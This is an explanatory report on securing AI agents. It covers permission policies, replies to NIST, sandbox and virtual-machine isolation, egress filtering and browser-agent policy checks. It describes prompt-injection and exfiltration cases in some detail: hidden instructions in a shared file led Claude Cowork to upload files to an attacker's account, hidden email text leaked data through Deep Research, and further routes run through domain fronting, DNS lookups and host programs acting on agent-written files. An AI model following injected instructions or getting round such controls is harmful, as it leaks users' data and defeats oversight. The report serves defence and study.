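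If the customer doesn't write a policy, the platform's default settings become the policy. A default that allows everything is unsafe, while one that refuses everything is safer but stops the agent from working until somebody adds permissions. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, but a single short rule can permit every request. A developer whose agent keeps failing shortly before a demonstration has a strong reason to write that rule.

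A better default would be to give an agent a few harmless permissions and make the developer ask for more. Mallah wants permissions to expire unless somebody renews them. Hayum and colleagues want AI developers to build in safe rules about when an agent must ask for approval, and to let organisations adjust those rules centrally. Both proposals give the platform or the model's maker some control over policy, at least until the customer decides.

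A policy can also be wrong. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the response from the AI search company Perplexity, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed permissions need complicated policies, which are hard to write, check and maintain. They suggest starting with role-based access control, in which a company gives permissions to a role, such as refund clerk, and assigns people or agents to it. They would combine this with a limit on the total risk an agent may take.

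AWS lets customers describe a rule in ordinary language and then review a Cedar version of it. This helps people who don't know Cedar, but the reviewer has to catch any errors in the translation. Formal verification can show that the software enforces a rule as written, but not that the shop has chosen the right rule.

Some policies are difficult to express in the mechanism. Brooker says most current authorisation systems lack the flexibility agents need, and their rules tend not to combine across tools. For example, a company might want to stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the company after it has read personnel files. Each tool handles only one of those steps, so something has to keep track of both steps.

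Free text is even harder to protect because, as Hayum and colleagues point out, an injection can corrupt a written summary without breaking any rule that software can check. They recommend having a person review such text before the agent acts on it.

### What the commenters told NIST

NIST's request closed on 9 March 2026, and NIST (2026) said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments from organisations and individuals. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review from the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments.

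In its summary, NIST found wide agreement that agents create new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The filings differ more on how much to rely on fixed controls outside the model and on what the government should do.

| Filer | Fixed controls outside the model | Role for government |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The starting point for agent security | Extend existing frameworks |
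| Mallah | The main defence, with AI monitors as a supplement | Require incident reports; set minimum standards for federal purchases |
| Li and colleagues | At least one such layer, alongside other defences | Publish a layered design that developers can use as a checklist |
| Anthropic | Hard boundaries around the agent, alongside other defences | Improve measurement and information-sharing; avoid mandated designs |
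| TechNet | Combine them with defences that adapt | Give risk-based guidance; avoid one-size-fits-all requirements |
| CCIA | Combine them with defences that use reasoning | Define the safety outcomes, not the methods |

Wallsten and Oh Lam name four filers that wanted at least one fixed layer outside the model: Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, and the security software companies Elastic and CrowdStrike. Perplexity's filing clearly asks for one. Li and colleagues' examples include allowlists for tools, limits on how often an agent may transfer money or delete files, and checks on the format of each call. A platform provider or an application developer could build any of these, so asking for such a layer does not settle who should run it.

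The Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for less than the review suggests. In its filing, the Forum recommends combining deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", but does not say which should come first. It also warns that unsafe configuration, such as extending an agent beyond the setting its designers intended, can turn one manipulated prompt into a much larger breach. A fixed layer does not prevent unsafe configuration, because people have to configure that layer too.

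The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that agents need more supervision while they run, because access limits leave some risk even when an agent's credentials are valid. It proposes making oversight a separate technical layer, with a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, including attacks that the controls blocked. Those reports could show whether a control is stopping attacks or has never been tested by one.

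Many companies and trade associations feared prescriptive rules. Anthropic warned that the government could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best, and that a specific technical requirement would probably be too narrow to be widely useful or too broad to be effective. CCIA cited aviation, where regulators have moved towards performance-based rules.

These filers or their members would have to follow any rules, so they have an interest in keeping the rules loose. The outcome-based rules they prefer would also be hard to apply, because they require a way to measure the outcome, and Anthropic itself says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. Until there is, a regulator can more easily check whether a company has a particular control than whether it is safe.

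ACT raised a different concern on behalf of small developers, warning that guidance often assumes the resources of a very large company. It cited a Reuters report that small US defence suppliers face high costs to comply with new cybersecurity requirements, and that limited audit capacity and uncertainty are leading some to leave the industry or reconsider their place in it. ACT asked for a basic set of practices that most developers could manage, with stricter controls based on how much power an agent has to act rather than which model it uses.

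Wallsten and Oh Lam say that ACT was the only filer to raise competition directly, but TechNet warned about reduced competition and lock-in, and Anthropic described open standards as a tool of competition policy. Wallsten and Oh Lam are not very worried about any one company writing the rules to suit itself, because so many firms supply different parts of an agent system. They worry more about the choice of a standard. If NIST adopts one company's design for agent identity, every other firm has to build around it. Even a voluntary standard could have this effect, because courts, insurers and government buyers may come to expect it.

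The wording of a standard could matter a lot to small firms. If it required every consequential tool call to pass a check the agent cannot alter, a small developer could comply using open-source software or permissions in an existing database. Requiring a commercial gateway would give the same protection but favour the companies that sell gateways.

### Four questions to ask of any control

The arguments on both sides come down to four questions.

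1. Can the agent bypass the control there? If the agent can edit the check, persuade it or reach the same result by another route, the control needs to move or cover more.
2. Who knows the intent? A rule that depends on the task has to come from the developer or the deploying organisation, even if the platform enforces it.
3. Who can fix it for all? If the same repair would help every customer, the platform provider should usually make it.
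4. Who bears the loss? A party that would lose little from a failure may not spend enough to prevent it.

For the shop's support agent, the answers differ from one control to another.

| Control | Can the agent bypass it there? | Who knows the intent? | Who can fix it for all? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the agent away from other companies' systems | Not easily, if the platform enforces it from outside the agent's environment | The platform provider, since the rule is the same for every customer | The platform provider | Any company on the platform |
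| One customer's record per session | Yes, if it is only an instruction in the prompt; no, if the database enforces it | The developer and the shop | Nobody, because each application needs its own rule | The shop and its customers |
| Web access only to listed sites | Yes, if a listed site can pass data on | The developer, who knows which sites the task needs | The platform provider can fix the filter, but not a bad list | Mostly the shop and its customers |

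The platform provider should enforce the separation between companies, and the shop's database should enforce the limit on records. For web access, the developer should supply the list and the platform should apply it.

The hardest cases arise when the platform provider could fix a flaw for everyone but its customers would bear nearly all the loss. A customer cannot assume that the provider will fix the flaw quickly, but it can ask for a deadline in its contract and, in the meantime, reduce the number of records the agent can reach.

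## Isolating the place where the agent runs

Platform providers usually use isolation, or sandboxing, to keep one company's agent away from another company's systems. Isolation also protects the host, the machine the agent runs on.

A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a compromised agent with free network access could send out a programmer's login keys, and that one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

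### Five kinds of isolation

The kinds of isolation differ mainly in how much they share with the host. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs open files, start processes and send network traffic by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. A hostile program that exploits a serious flaw in the kernel can take over everything that depends on that kernel.

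An operating-system process sandbox runs a program directly on the host's kernel and restricts what it can access. Examples are Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Such a sandbox may cover only part of an agent. According to Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code, the agent's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) run on the host outside the sandbox. A separate package applies the same restrictions to the whole agent. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

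A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. How well the container isolates the program depends on its settings. A strict configuration in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* has no external network, lets the agent read code but not change it, and allows at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes.

gVisor adds a kernel layer of its own to a container. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so hostile code would have to break gVisor before it could attack the host's kernel. Anthropic puts the slowdown at about zero for pure calculation, roughly double for simple system calls, and 10 to 200 times for work that opens and closes many files. If an agent's job is 95% calculation and 5% file work, and the file work runs 20 times slower, the whole job takes nearly twice as long.

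A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the host, with help from features built into the processor. Firecracker makes its virtual machines smaller than full ones by leaving out simulated devices they don't need.

| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | Cost | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | Very low | A developer on their own machine |
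| Container | The kernel | Low, but needs careful configuration | Organisations that already use containers |
| Container with gVisor | The hardware, with limited access to the kernel | Slow for heavy file work | Services that run untrusted code or many customers' agents |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware and the hypervisor | Starts in under 125 milliseconds; adds under 5 MiB of memory | Cloud platforms |
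| Full virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | A full start-up and more memory | Organisations that require a separate kernel, and users who cannot judge an agent's commands |

### Virtual machines or containers

Virtual machines add a barrier against hostile code that exploits a kernel flaw. In an ordinary container, one such flaw may let the code reach the host and every other container on it. In a virtual machine, the code takes over only the virtual machine's own kernel and still has to get past the hypervisor. A platform provider that puts many customers on the same hardware therefore has good reason to use virtual machines.

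Rashidi's July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of weakness that researchers had put into containers. The benchmark is stronger evidence of risk in badly configured or outdated containers than in sound ones. Rashidi also confirmed four published flaws, all since patched, in coding tools or the container software that many agent sandboxes use.

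Virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor. Anthropic rates both as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly, and notes that a virtual machine's security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the code that simulates devices. A full virtual machine usually has more of that code than Firecracker, which gives an attacker more to attack. The order from weakest to strongest is therefore only approximate.

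None of these barriers protects data that the owner puts inside them. Even a read-only copy of a project can contain passwords.

For a programmer working alone, the files the agent needs may be worth more than anything an attacker could gain by exploiting the kernel. Removing passwords from the project folder could then improve security more than replacing a container with a virtual machine.

### Anthropic's three designs

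Anthropic isolates its three main agent products in different ways, depending on what the agent needs to reach and whether the user can judge its actions.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and keeps the files only for the session. The code never runs on the user's machine, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another. The design also limits the agent, which has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's own folders.

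Claude Code needs the programmer's files, shell and network. At launch, it could read files freely but asked for permission before writing, running a shell command or using the network. Most users could judge those requests, but within weeks some were tiring of them, and Anthropic added a process sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within the project but has no network access by default.

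Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped. Of every 100 actions that used to prompt for permission, 84 now run without anyone reviewing them, so the gain in safety depends on the agent being unable to escape the sandbox and on the sandbox's limits being tight enough.

Claude Cowork does office work on a user's desktop computer. Anthropic did not expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it used a full virtual machine. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay on the host. Users can give the agent permission to read the folder, to read and write, or to read and write but not delete. A compromised agent could still damage files in a folder it can write to. The virtual machine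 also prevents a company's security software from observing the agent's activity.

At first, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside the machine had the authority to lift the restrictions. Claude Code's isolation is weaker because a process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can therefore get a command run without the sandbox.

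Cowork's agent loop first ran inside a virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left the agent's code running in the virtual machine. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault even when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach.

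That is a reasonable tradeoff for a desktop product, but because the harness now runs on the host, an attacker who exploited a flaw in it would already be outside the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some need to work with programs there, such as databases. The virtual machine therefore does not limit the damage a malicious or faulty server could do. Anthropic treats these servers like any software the user chooses to install and leaves companies to decide which ones to allow.

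Other agents are less separated from their controls. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on a user's own system and accept third-party add-ons. All four enforced their limits on files at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text processing may also be able to bypass the limits. Pirch and colleagues argue that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws they found.

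Some products sold as controls for agents don't isolate the agent, so a buyer who needs isolation has to get it elsewhere. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy checks in the same process as the agent. Zou and colleagues are promoting their own system, but they quote Microsoft's description of the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

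### Keeping an agent's apps apart

A sandbox around a whole agent does not separate the tools inside it from one another. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tested a design for assistants that use apps from different suppliers. Each app runs in its own environment with its own instance of the model. A central hub passes each request to the right app, and an app needs the user's permission to contact another app or read stored data.

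In one test, a dishonest ride-booking app told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. The instruction worked in a comparison system that ran all the apps together, but it failed in IsolateGPT because it reached only the dishonest app's own instance of the model.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark. In the comparison system, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, and each request came with a warning. Even a user who approved every request would have let through well under half as many attacks.

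On standard tasks that used apps, IsolateGPT gave correct answers as often as the comparison system. It added less than 30% to the time for 78 of 103 queries (76%), but 42 of the 103 used no apps, so they had nothing to isolate.

| Type of query | Number | Average time without isolation | Average time with isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
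| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several separate apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Apps working together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

The time roughly doubled in the cases where isolation between apps mattered most. Most of the increase came from planning, because each app's instance of the model plans its own steps. Faster models would shorten the wait but wouldn't remove the extra planning.

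### Undoing what an agent did

A sandbox can also make some damage reversible. A checkpoint saves a copy of the sandbox's state, and a rollback returns the sandbox to that state. The rollback has to restore files and the memory of running programs together, because a program could otherwise keep running with references to files that no longer exist.

Existing systems usually copy the entire state, which takes too long after every step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the paper's coding tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files.

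DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and an average of 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. E2B, a sandbox that runs agents in virtual machines, took 1,072 and 425 milliseconds on the same tasks. At these speeds, saving 200 checkpoints takes about three and a half minutes with E2B and about two seconds with DeltaBox. DeltaBox also does this work while the agent is waiting for the model, so the agent loses no time.

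Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox to speed up training and the kind of search in which an agent tries several solutions and backtracks. It runs inside a Firecracker virtual machine, which provides the isolation. DeltaBox is useful for containment because its checkpoints have low enough overhead to be taken before every risky step.

Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) uses rollback as a safety measure. It treats each tool call like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace, and Yan accepts a slower agent in exchange. Rashidi reports that in Yan's own evaluation, the system intercepted all high-risk commands and every rollback succeeded. However, Rashidi warns that researchers who propose isolation or access controls generally test them only against attacks they designed themselves.

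An overlay filesystem is a simpler method that needs no new research. It stores the agent's changes in a separate layer, and Anthropic suggests using one so that a person can inspect the changes before applying or discarding them.

Rollback works only inside the sandbox, so an estimate of potential damage should count an action as reversible only if its effects stay there.

### Gaps between checking and acting

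Software often checks something and acts on it a moment later. If the thing changes in between, the check no longer applies. For example, a browser agent might read a page and decide to press a button, but the page could change before the agent presses it.

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of the environments in which agents act, two of them about this gap. One introduced a set of 66 tasks to measure it. Three defences combined reduced the share of runs with the gap from 12% to 8%. The other paper found the gap in ten open-source browser agents.

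Rashidi points out that tools connected through MCP can create the same problem. An agent may check a tool's description only when it first finds the tool, and trust it from then on. The supplier of a remote tool can change the tool after the user has approved it, whereas a company can keep a local tool at a version it has inspected. Rashidi suggests that checking again just before use could help with both web pages and tools.

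At start-up, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the programmer whether to trust the folder. Those settings could include hooks, so a stranger's project could run commands on the programmer's machine before the programmer answered.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this kind. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the programmer's answer before processing a project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. A sandbox for the agent's shell commands would not have prevented the problem, because hooks run outside it.

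Files that leave the sandbox can also cause problems. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July 2026 that four coding agents could affect the host because trusted programs on it acted on files the agents had written.

Anthropic's guide warns of a similar danger with Claude Code's own settings. If a sandboxed session can change them, it can leave behind hooks or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the program starts. The package that isolates the whole agent blocks the riskiest changes by default. On Linux, however, it builds its list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't cover projects the agent creates later. Anthropic recommends reviewing every writable folder after an unattended run. Until that review is done, it is safest to open the agent's files only in another isolated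 environment.

Rashidi also found that none of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared test. A company that can afford only one improvement therefore cannot learn from these papers whether a stronger sandbox or narrower permissions would stop more attacks.

### Standard parts and custom parts

The standard isolation software, including gVisor, the hypervisors and seccomp (a Linux filter for system calls), held in all three of Anthropic's products. The failures were in code Anthropic had written around it. In one, settings loaded too early. In another, a custom proxy that checked Cowork's outgoing traffic let data leave through an approved destination. Anthropic concludes that developers should be wary of custom components because attackers have tested the standard ones for much longer.

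This is one company's account of a few incidents. Standard software has flaws too, as the published container flaw shows, but many people check a widely used component, while a company that writes its own sandbox may be the only one checking it.

Some custom code is always needed to connect the sandbox to the right folders, tools and networks. That code should be as small as possible and get most of the security review. Anthropic therefore concentrated its review on the newer code around gVisor before claude.ai launched. For the same reason, it is better to use a platform that supplies the connecting code along with the sandbox.

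### Who supplies the isolation

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) compares four vendors and credits only OpenAI with its own sandbox for agents' tools. According to the study, the other three, AWS, Anthropic and Google, give customers guidance on building one.

That count is too low, because all four vendors supply some isolation themselves. Anthropic runs both the agent and the sandbox in its Managed Agents service, and it runs cloud sessions of Claude Code in virtual machines. AWS's AgentCore gives each agent session its own isolated environment. Ansari's own evidence for Google includes usage limits for a sandbox in which agents run code.

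Ansari's finding still holds for some of the products in the study. For instance, a developer who uses Anthropic's shell or computer-control tools through its API has to provide the environment where the actions run. Two customers of the same vendor can therefore have very different protection, so a contract should name the product as well as the company.

Developers who don't want to build a sandbox can also get one from another supplier. Anthropic lists six, including Cloudflare, E2B and Vercel.

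AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* argues for running agents in a customer's cloud environment, where the customer's access and network limits already apply. It says that an agent on a laptop inherits all of the user's permissions and any isolation already in place. AWS benefits if customers move their agents to its cloud. Cowork's virtual machine shows that a desktop agent can have strong isolation too, but on a laptop somebody has to set up that isolation, and the user may be able to turn it off.

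Companies that let staff run agents on their own machines need a way to make isolation compulsory. According to Anthropic's guide, the built-in sandbox for shell commands is the only kind of isolation that Claude Code can enforce itself, through settings that an administrator controls. A company can give its programmers a standard container, but Claude Code will also run without it unless the company uses its device-management software to block Claude Code from running outside the container.

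## Restricting what the agent can send out

Egress control limits outbound connections from the agent's environment. It can remove the agent's ability to communicate externally, which is one part of the lethal trifecta.

Researchers have done little work on egress control, which restricts what an agent can send out. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review was mainly about it, so most of the evidence comes from incident reports and vendors' own documentation.

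### How the filtering works

The first step is to block all outgoing traffic. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux runs each shell command in a separate network namespace with no outside connection. A command therefore can't reach the outside network by ignoring a setting.

The next step is to list the permitted destinations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, gives each role its own list. Research and development agents can reach Anthropic's model, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, while operations agents can reach the model, Slack and Telegram. The list should use domain names, because the IP addresses of large services keep changing. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, rejects rules based on IP addresses for this reason.

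The agent's traffic then has to go through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf and checks each one against the list. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a firewall rule to reject any traffic that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. But some programs don't support proxies. Most database drivers, for example, can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted host. Anthropic's workaround is to run the command outside the sandbox, where no filter applies.

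Most web traffic is encrypted, which limits what the proxy can check. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the company's firewall reads the site's name from the opening message of an encrypted connection and doesn't decrypt ordinary permitted traffic. But the software in the sandbox supplies that name, so it can sometimes give a permitted name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. This is called domain fronting, and both Anthropic and Docker, which also makes a sandbox for agents, warn about it.

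A proxy can instead decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, does this, so its rules can permit access to one folder on a site or refuse uploads. Every program in the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this required installing the certificate in several places and configuring common package managers to use it. A decrypting proxy can also read any password that passes through it, so it needs strong protection.

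Restricting name lookups is the last step and is easy to forget. Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up the site's numerical address on a name server. A program can leak a secret by including it in the name it looks up. An attacker who runs the name server for that domain receives the secret, even though the proxy would have refused the connection. The sandbox company E2B permits lookups through a public name server by default and acknowledges that this leaves a gap. It recommends that customers run their own name server or use none. If they use none, E2B connects to permitted domains on the agent's behalf.

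The result of a DNS lookup can also cause trouble, because a permitted domain name may point to a machine inside the company. Codex refuses such names unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this check "best-effort", because the name can point to a different machine by the time Codex connects.

### The Cowork leak

Data got out of Claude Cowork even though it had an allowlist and a proxy. The allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, the service programs use to access Claude, because Cowork needs it to run.

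The attack that an outside party reported to Anthropic started with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with the agent. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file storage. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list of allowed destinations. Nothing broke out of the sandbox during the attack.

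Anthropic now thinks of the allowlist as a "capability grant" instead of a filter on destinations, because permitting a domain permits every function the agent can reach there. Cowork, for example, needed the function that runs the model, but the same address also accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

To fix the leak, Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts requests to the API. It passes only those carrying the token issued to the current session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

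Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers, where a request from a hijacked Cowork session looks the same as a request from any other program with a valid key. Only the virtual machine could detect that the request came from a session with a different token.

Anthropic was the platform provider, the application developer and the owner of the destination, and it still had to put the check on the user's machine. Companies that fill only one of these roles have even less information. A cloud provider doesn't know which GitHub accounts its customer uses, and GitHub doesn't know that a request with a stranger's key came from that customer's sandbox. The check therefore belongs at the edge of the agent's environment. The platform can supply a proxy that reads requests, but the developer or the deploying organisation has to specify which accounts to accept.

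*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a stricter design in SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents. A relay outside the agent's environment forwards the agent's requests to the model and adds the credentials itself. By default the relay forwards only requests to run the model, so it would have blocked the file upload whichever key the agent used. The relay is also harder for an agent to tamper with than a proxy in the same virtual machine as the agent.

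### Five permitted domains

The same check is worth making for every domain on a list. Suppose a coding agent downloads code and packages, and posts its results in the company's Slack channel. It might need these five domains:

| Permitted domain | What the agent needs it for | Could it also pass data to an attacker? | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Running the model | Yes, as in the Cowork leak | Only requests with this session's token |
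| github.com | Downloading source code | Yes, in a comment or in code sent to the attacker's project | Only the company's private projects |
| registry.npmjs.org | Downloading JavaScript packages | Yes, because anyone with an account can publish a package | Downloads only |
| hooks.slack.com | Posting results | Yes, because other companies' channels use the same domain | Only the company's own channel address |
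| json-schema.org | Reading reference pages | Hardly, unless the attacker can read the site's logs | A local copy of the pages |

Four of the five could pass data to a stranger, and a filter that checks only names treats them all the same. All the narrower rules except the local copy need a proxy that can read the requests.

A simpler option is to allow only the kinds of request that normally read data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes such a setting for the cloud version of Codex. In this example, the setting would stop the agent from publishing a package, but it would also block the Slack message. It would also stop Git from downloading code in the usual way, because Git requests the files with a POST request, the kind normally used for uploads. A read request can still carry data out in its address, but only an attacker who can see the requests the site receives could use this.

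Removing a domain from the allowlist is safer than limiting what the agent can do there. The network policy described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* can redirect package requests to internal copies, so the agent needs access to fewer outside sites.

Ready-made lists contain far more than five domains. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list has about 70, including github.com and google.com. PromptArmor, a security firm, says data can leave through several of them. *Permission Denied* used a list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code's web version. A developer who chooses a ready-made list allows every function of every site on it.

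Some of those functions give the agent access to things nobody intended it to have. In one set of coding tasks that the *Avalon-M1* team used, a permitted package service also supplied later versions of the project the agent was working on, so an agent could have downloaded the solution.

### When the user pastes in the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, an employee pasted in a prompt that led Claude to leak cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own caution was almost no protection against this prompt. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 96% isn't a general success rate.

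Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Because the instruction came from the user, only limits in the environment would have worked. An egress rule could have blocked the upload whatever its reason, and file restrictions could have kept the agent from accessing the credentials.

Users must not be able to override the egress rule. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user, and an employee who has just pasted in the attacker's prompt may well agree. A stricter setting refuses every domain outside the allowlist without asking. Even then, the attacker could have the data sent to a permitted domain, as in the Cowork leak.

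The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. Staff shared it on Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

### Agents on the vendor's servers

A company can filter only traffic that crosses a network it controls. Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that writes reports from web pages and connected accounts, runs on OpenAI's servers, so a company that uses it can't filter what it sends from there. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes how the security firm Radware got data out of Deep Research in 2025.

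Radware's researchers sent an email with instructions in white text on a white background. When the user asked Deep Research to summarise the inbox, the agent read the hidden text, found the employee's name and address, and opened a URL containing those details. The request went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's server without passing through the customer's network, so the customer's firewall could not block it and the network logs did not record it.

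Only OpenAI could fix the flaw. Radware reported it on 18 June, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, about seven weeks later. In that time, a customer who knew about the flaw could have disconnected the mailbox or stopped using the tool, but could not have filtered the traffic. Radware saw no sign that attackers had exploited the flaw.

A company that runs its own agent can have the same blind spot. Model providers offer tools, such as web search and code execution, that run on the providers' servers. *Who Grades the Agent?* blocks these tools by default because their traffic never passes through SplitBench's proxy. An agent with no internet access of its own may still be able to send data out through one of them.

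### Checking links

Research and browsing agents need the open web, so a short list of allowed sites is too restrictive for them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a link on a trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, and that people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses, built by a separate crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. If it isn't, the agent looks for another source or the user gets a warning. An address containing someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index. OpenAI uses this check for page visits in its Atlas browser and for searches and page visits in Deep Research.

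The check covers only data written into the address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, calls it a significant improvement but not a complete fix. An attacker can still learn a little from which public pages the agent opens, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. The post suggests making this channel less useful by stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. It also warns that every OpenAI product has to adopt the check, since the company's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked an earlier version of it.

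This control belongs with the platform provider. A small developer can't index the web, and everyone who uses the platform can share one index.

### Checking what a browser agent asks a website to do

Once a browser agent has opened a site where its user is logged in, it can do almost anything the user can. Rules about clicks don't help much, because a click in the same place may open an email on one page and delete it on another. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) also tried to stop an agent from going directly to a particular site, but it got there through a search engine.

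Their system, a browser extension, checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. A click that changes something on the site results in such a request, however the agent came to make it. The process has four steps:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which translates its requests into actions such as viewing a basket or placing an order.
2. The website or another trusted party writes policies for those actions, such as a maximum price for an order.
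3. A language model reads the user's task and selects the narrowest policies that allow it. The model reads nothing from the web at this stage, so a malicious page can't influence it.
4. The user confirms the policies, and the extension enforces them.

If the limit is $50, the extension blocks a $60 order even if the page's content led the agent to place it. Two $49 orders would both pass and cost the user $98 in total, so the extension can also limit the number of orders.

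ceLLMate blocked the prompt injections in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, and added 7.25% to 15% to the response time. The best models chose the right policies in more than 94% of cases. The user's confirmation is meant to catch the rest, if the user reads the request carefully.

The extension doesn't track where data came from, so if the policy lets an agent post comments, the agent can put private information in one. An action missing from the sitemap gets no protection, and Meng and colleagues wrote their map of 51 GitLab functions by hand. They expect websites to publish their own sitemaps because doing so protects users and takes about as much work as documenting an API. That may be optimistic, since a site gains little from a sitemap until browsers enforce it, and browser makers gain little from enforcing sitemaps until sites publish them.

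The operator of a shop's or bank's website knows what each request to it means, but the browser's maker and the agent's developer don't, so in this design a tool provider supplies part of the policy.

### What products do by default

Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent limit the agent's network access by default. Vercel and Upstash, which sell sandboxes for other people's agents, leave it open until the customer sets a policy. The limits in the table come from the companies' own documentation.

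| Product | Network access by default | A documented limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | The sandbox is off; once on, it starts with no permitted domains and asks about new ones | The domain list doesn't cover the built-in web tools or local MCP servers |
| Claude Code in the cloud | "Trusted" access | The default list behind it is long |
| Codex on the user's machine | Off | Turning it on without the separate proxy feature gives unrestricted access |
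| Codex in the cloud | Open during set-up, then off | Set-up scripts have full internet access |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A recommended list | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or set-up steps |
| Vercel Sandbox | Open | The firewall doesn't decrypt ordinary permitted traffic |
| Upstash Box | Open | A sandbox restored from a saved copy loses its network policy |

E2B can filter outbound traffic by domain name only on the two standard web ports. It filters all other traffic by IP address.

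Because the defaults differ, a developer who moves an agent from Codex's cloud to Vercel Sandbox would change the agent's internet access from none to full without choosing to.

The most common weakness is a filter that covers the agent's shell but not its other tools. GitHub says its firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, and warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same egress rules to web browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and add-ons, but found that few agents filter traffic at all. Running the whole agent behind one filter mostly fixes this, but doesn't cover tools hosted by others.

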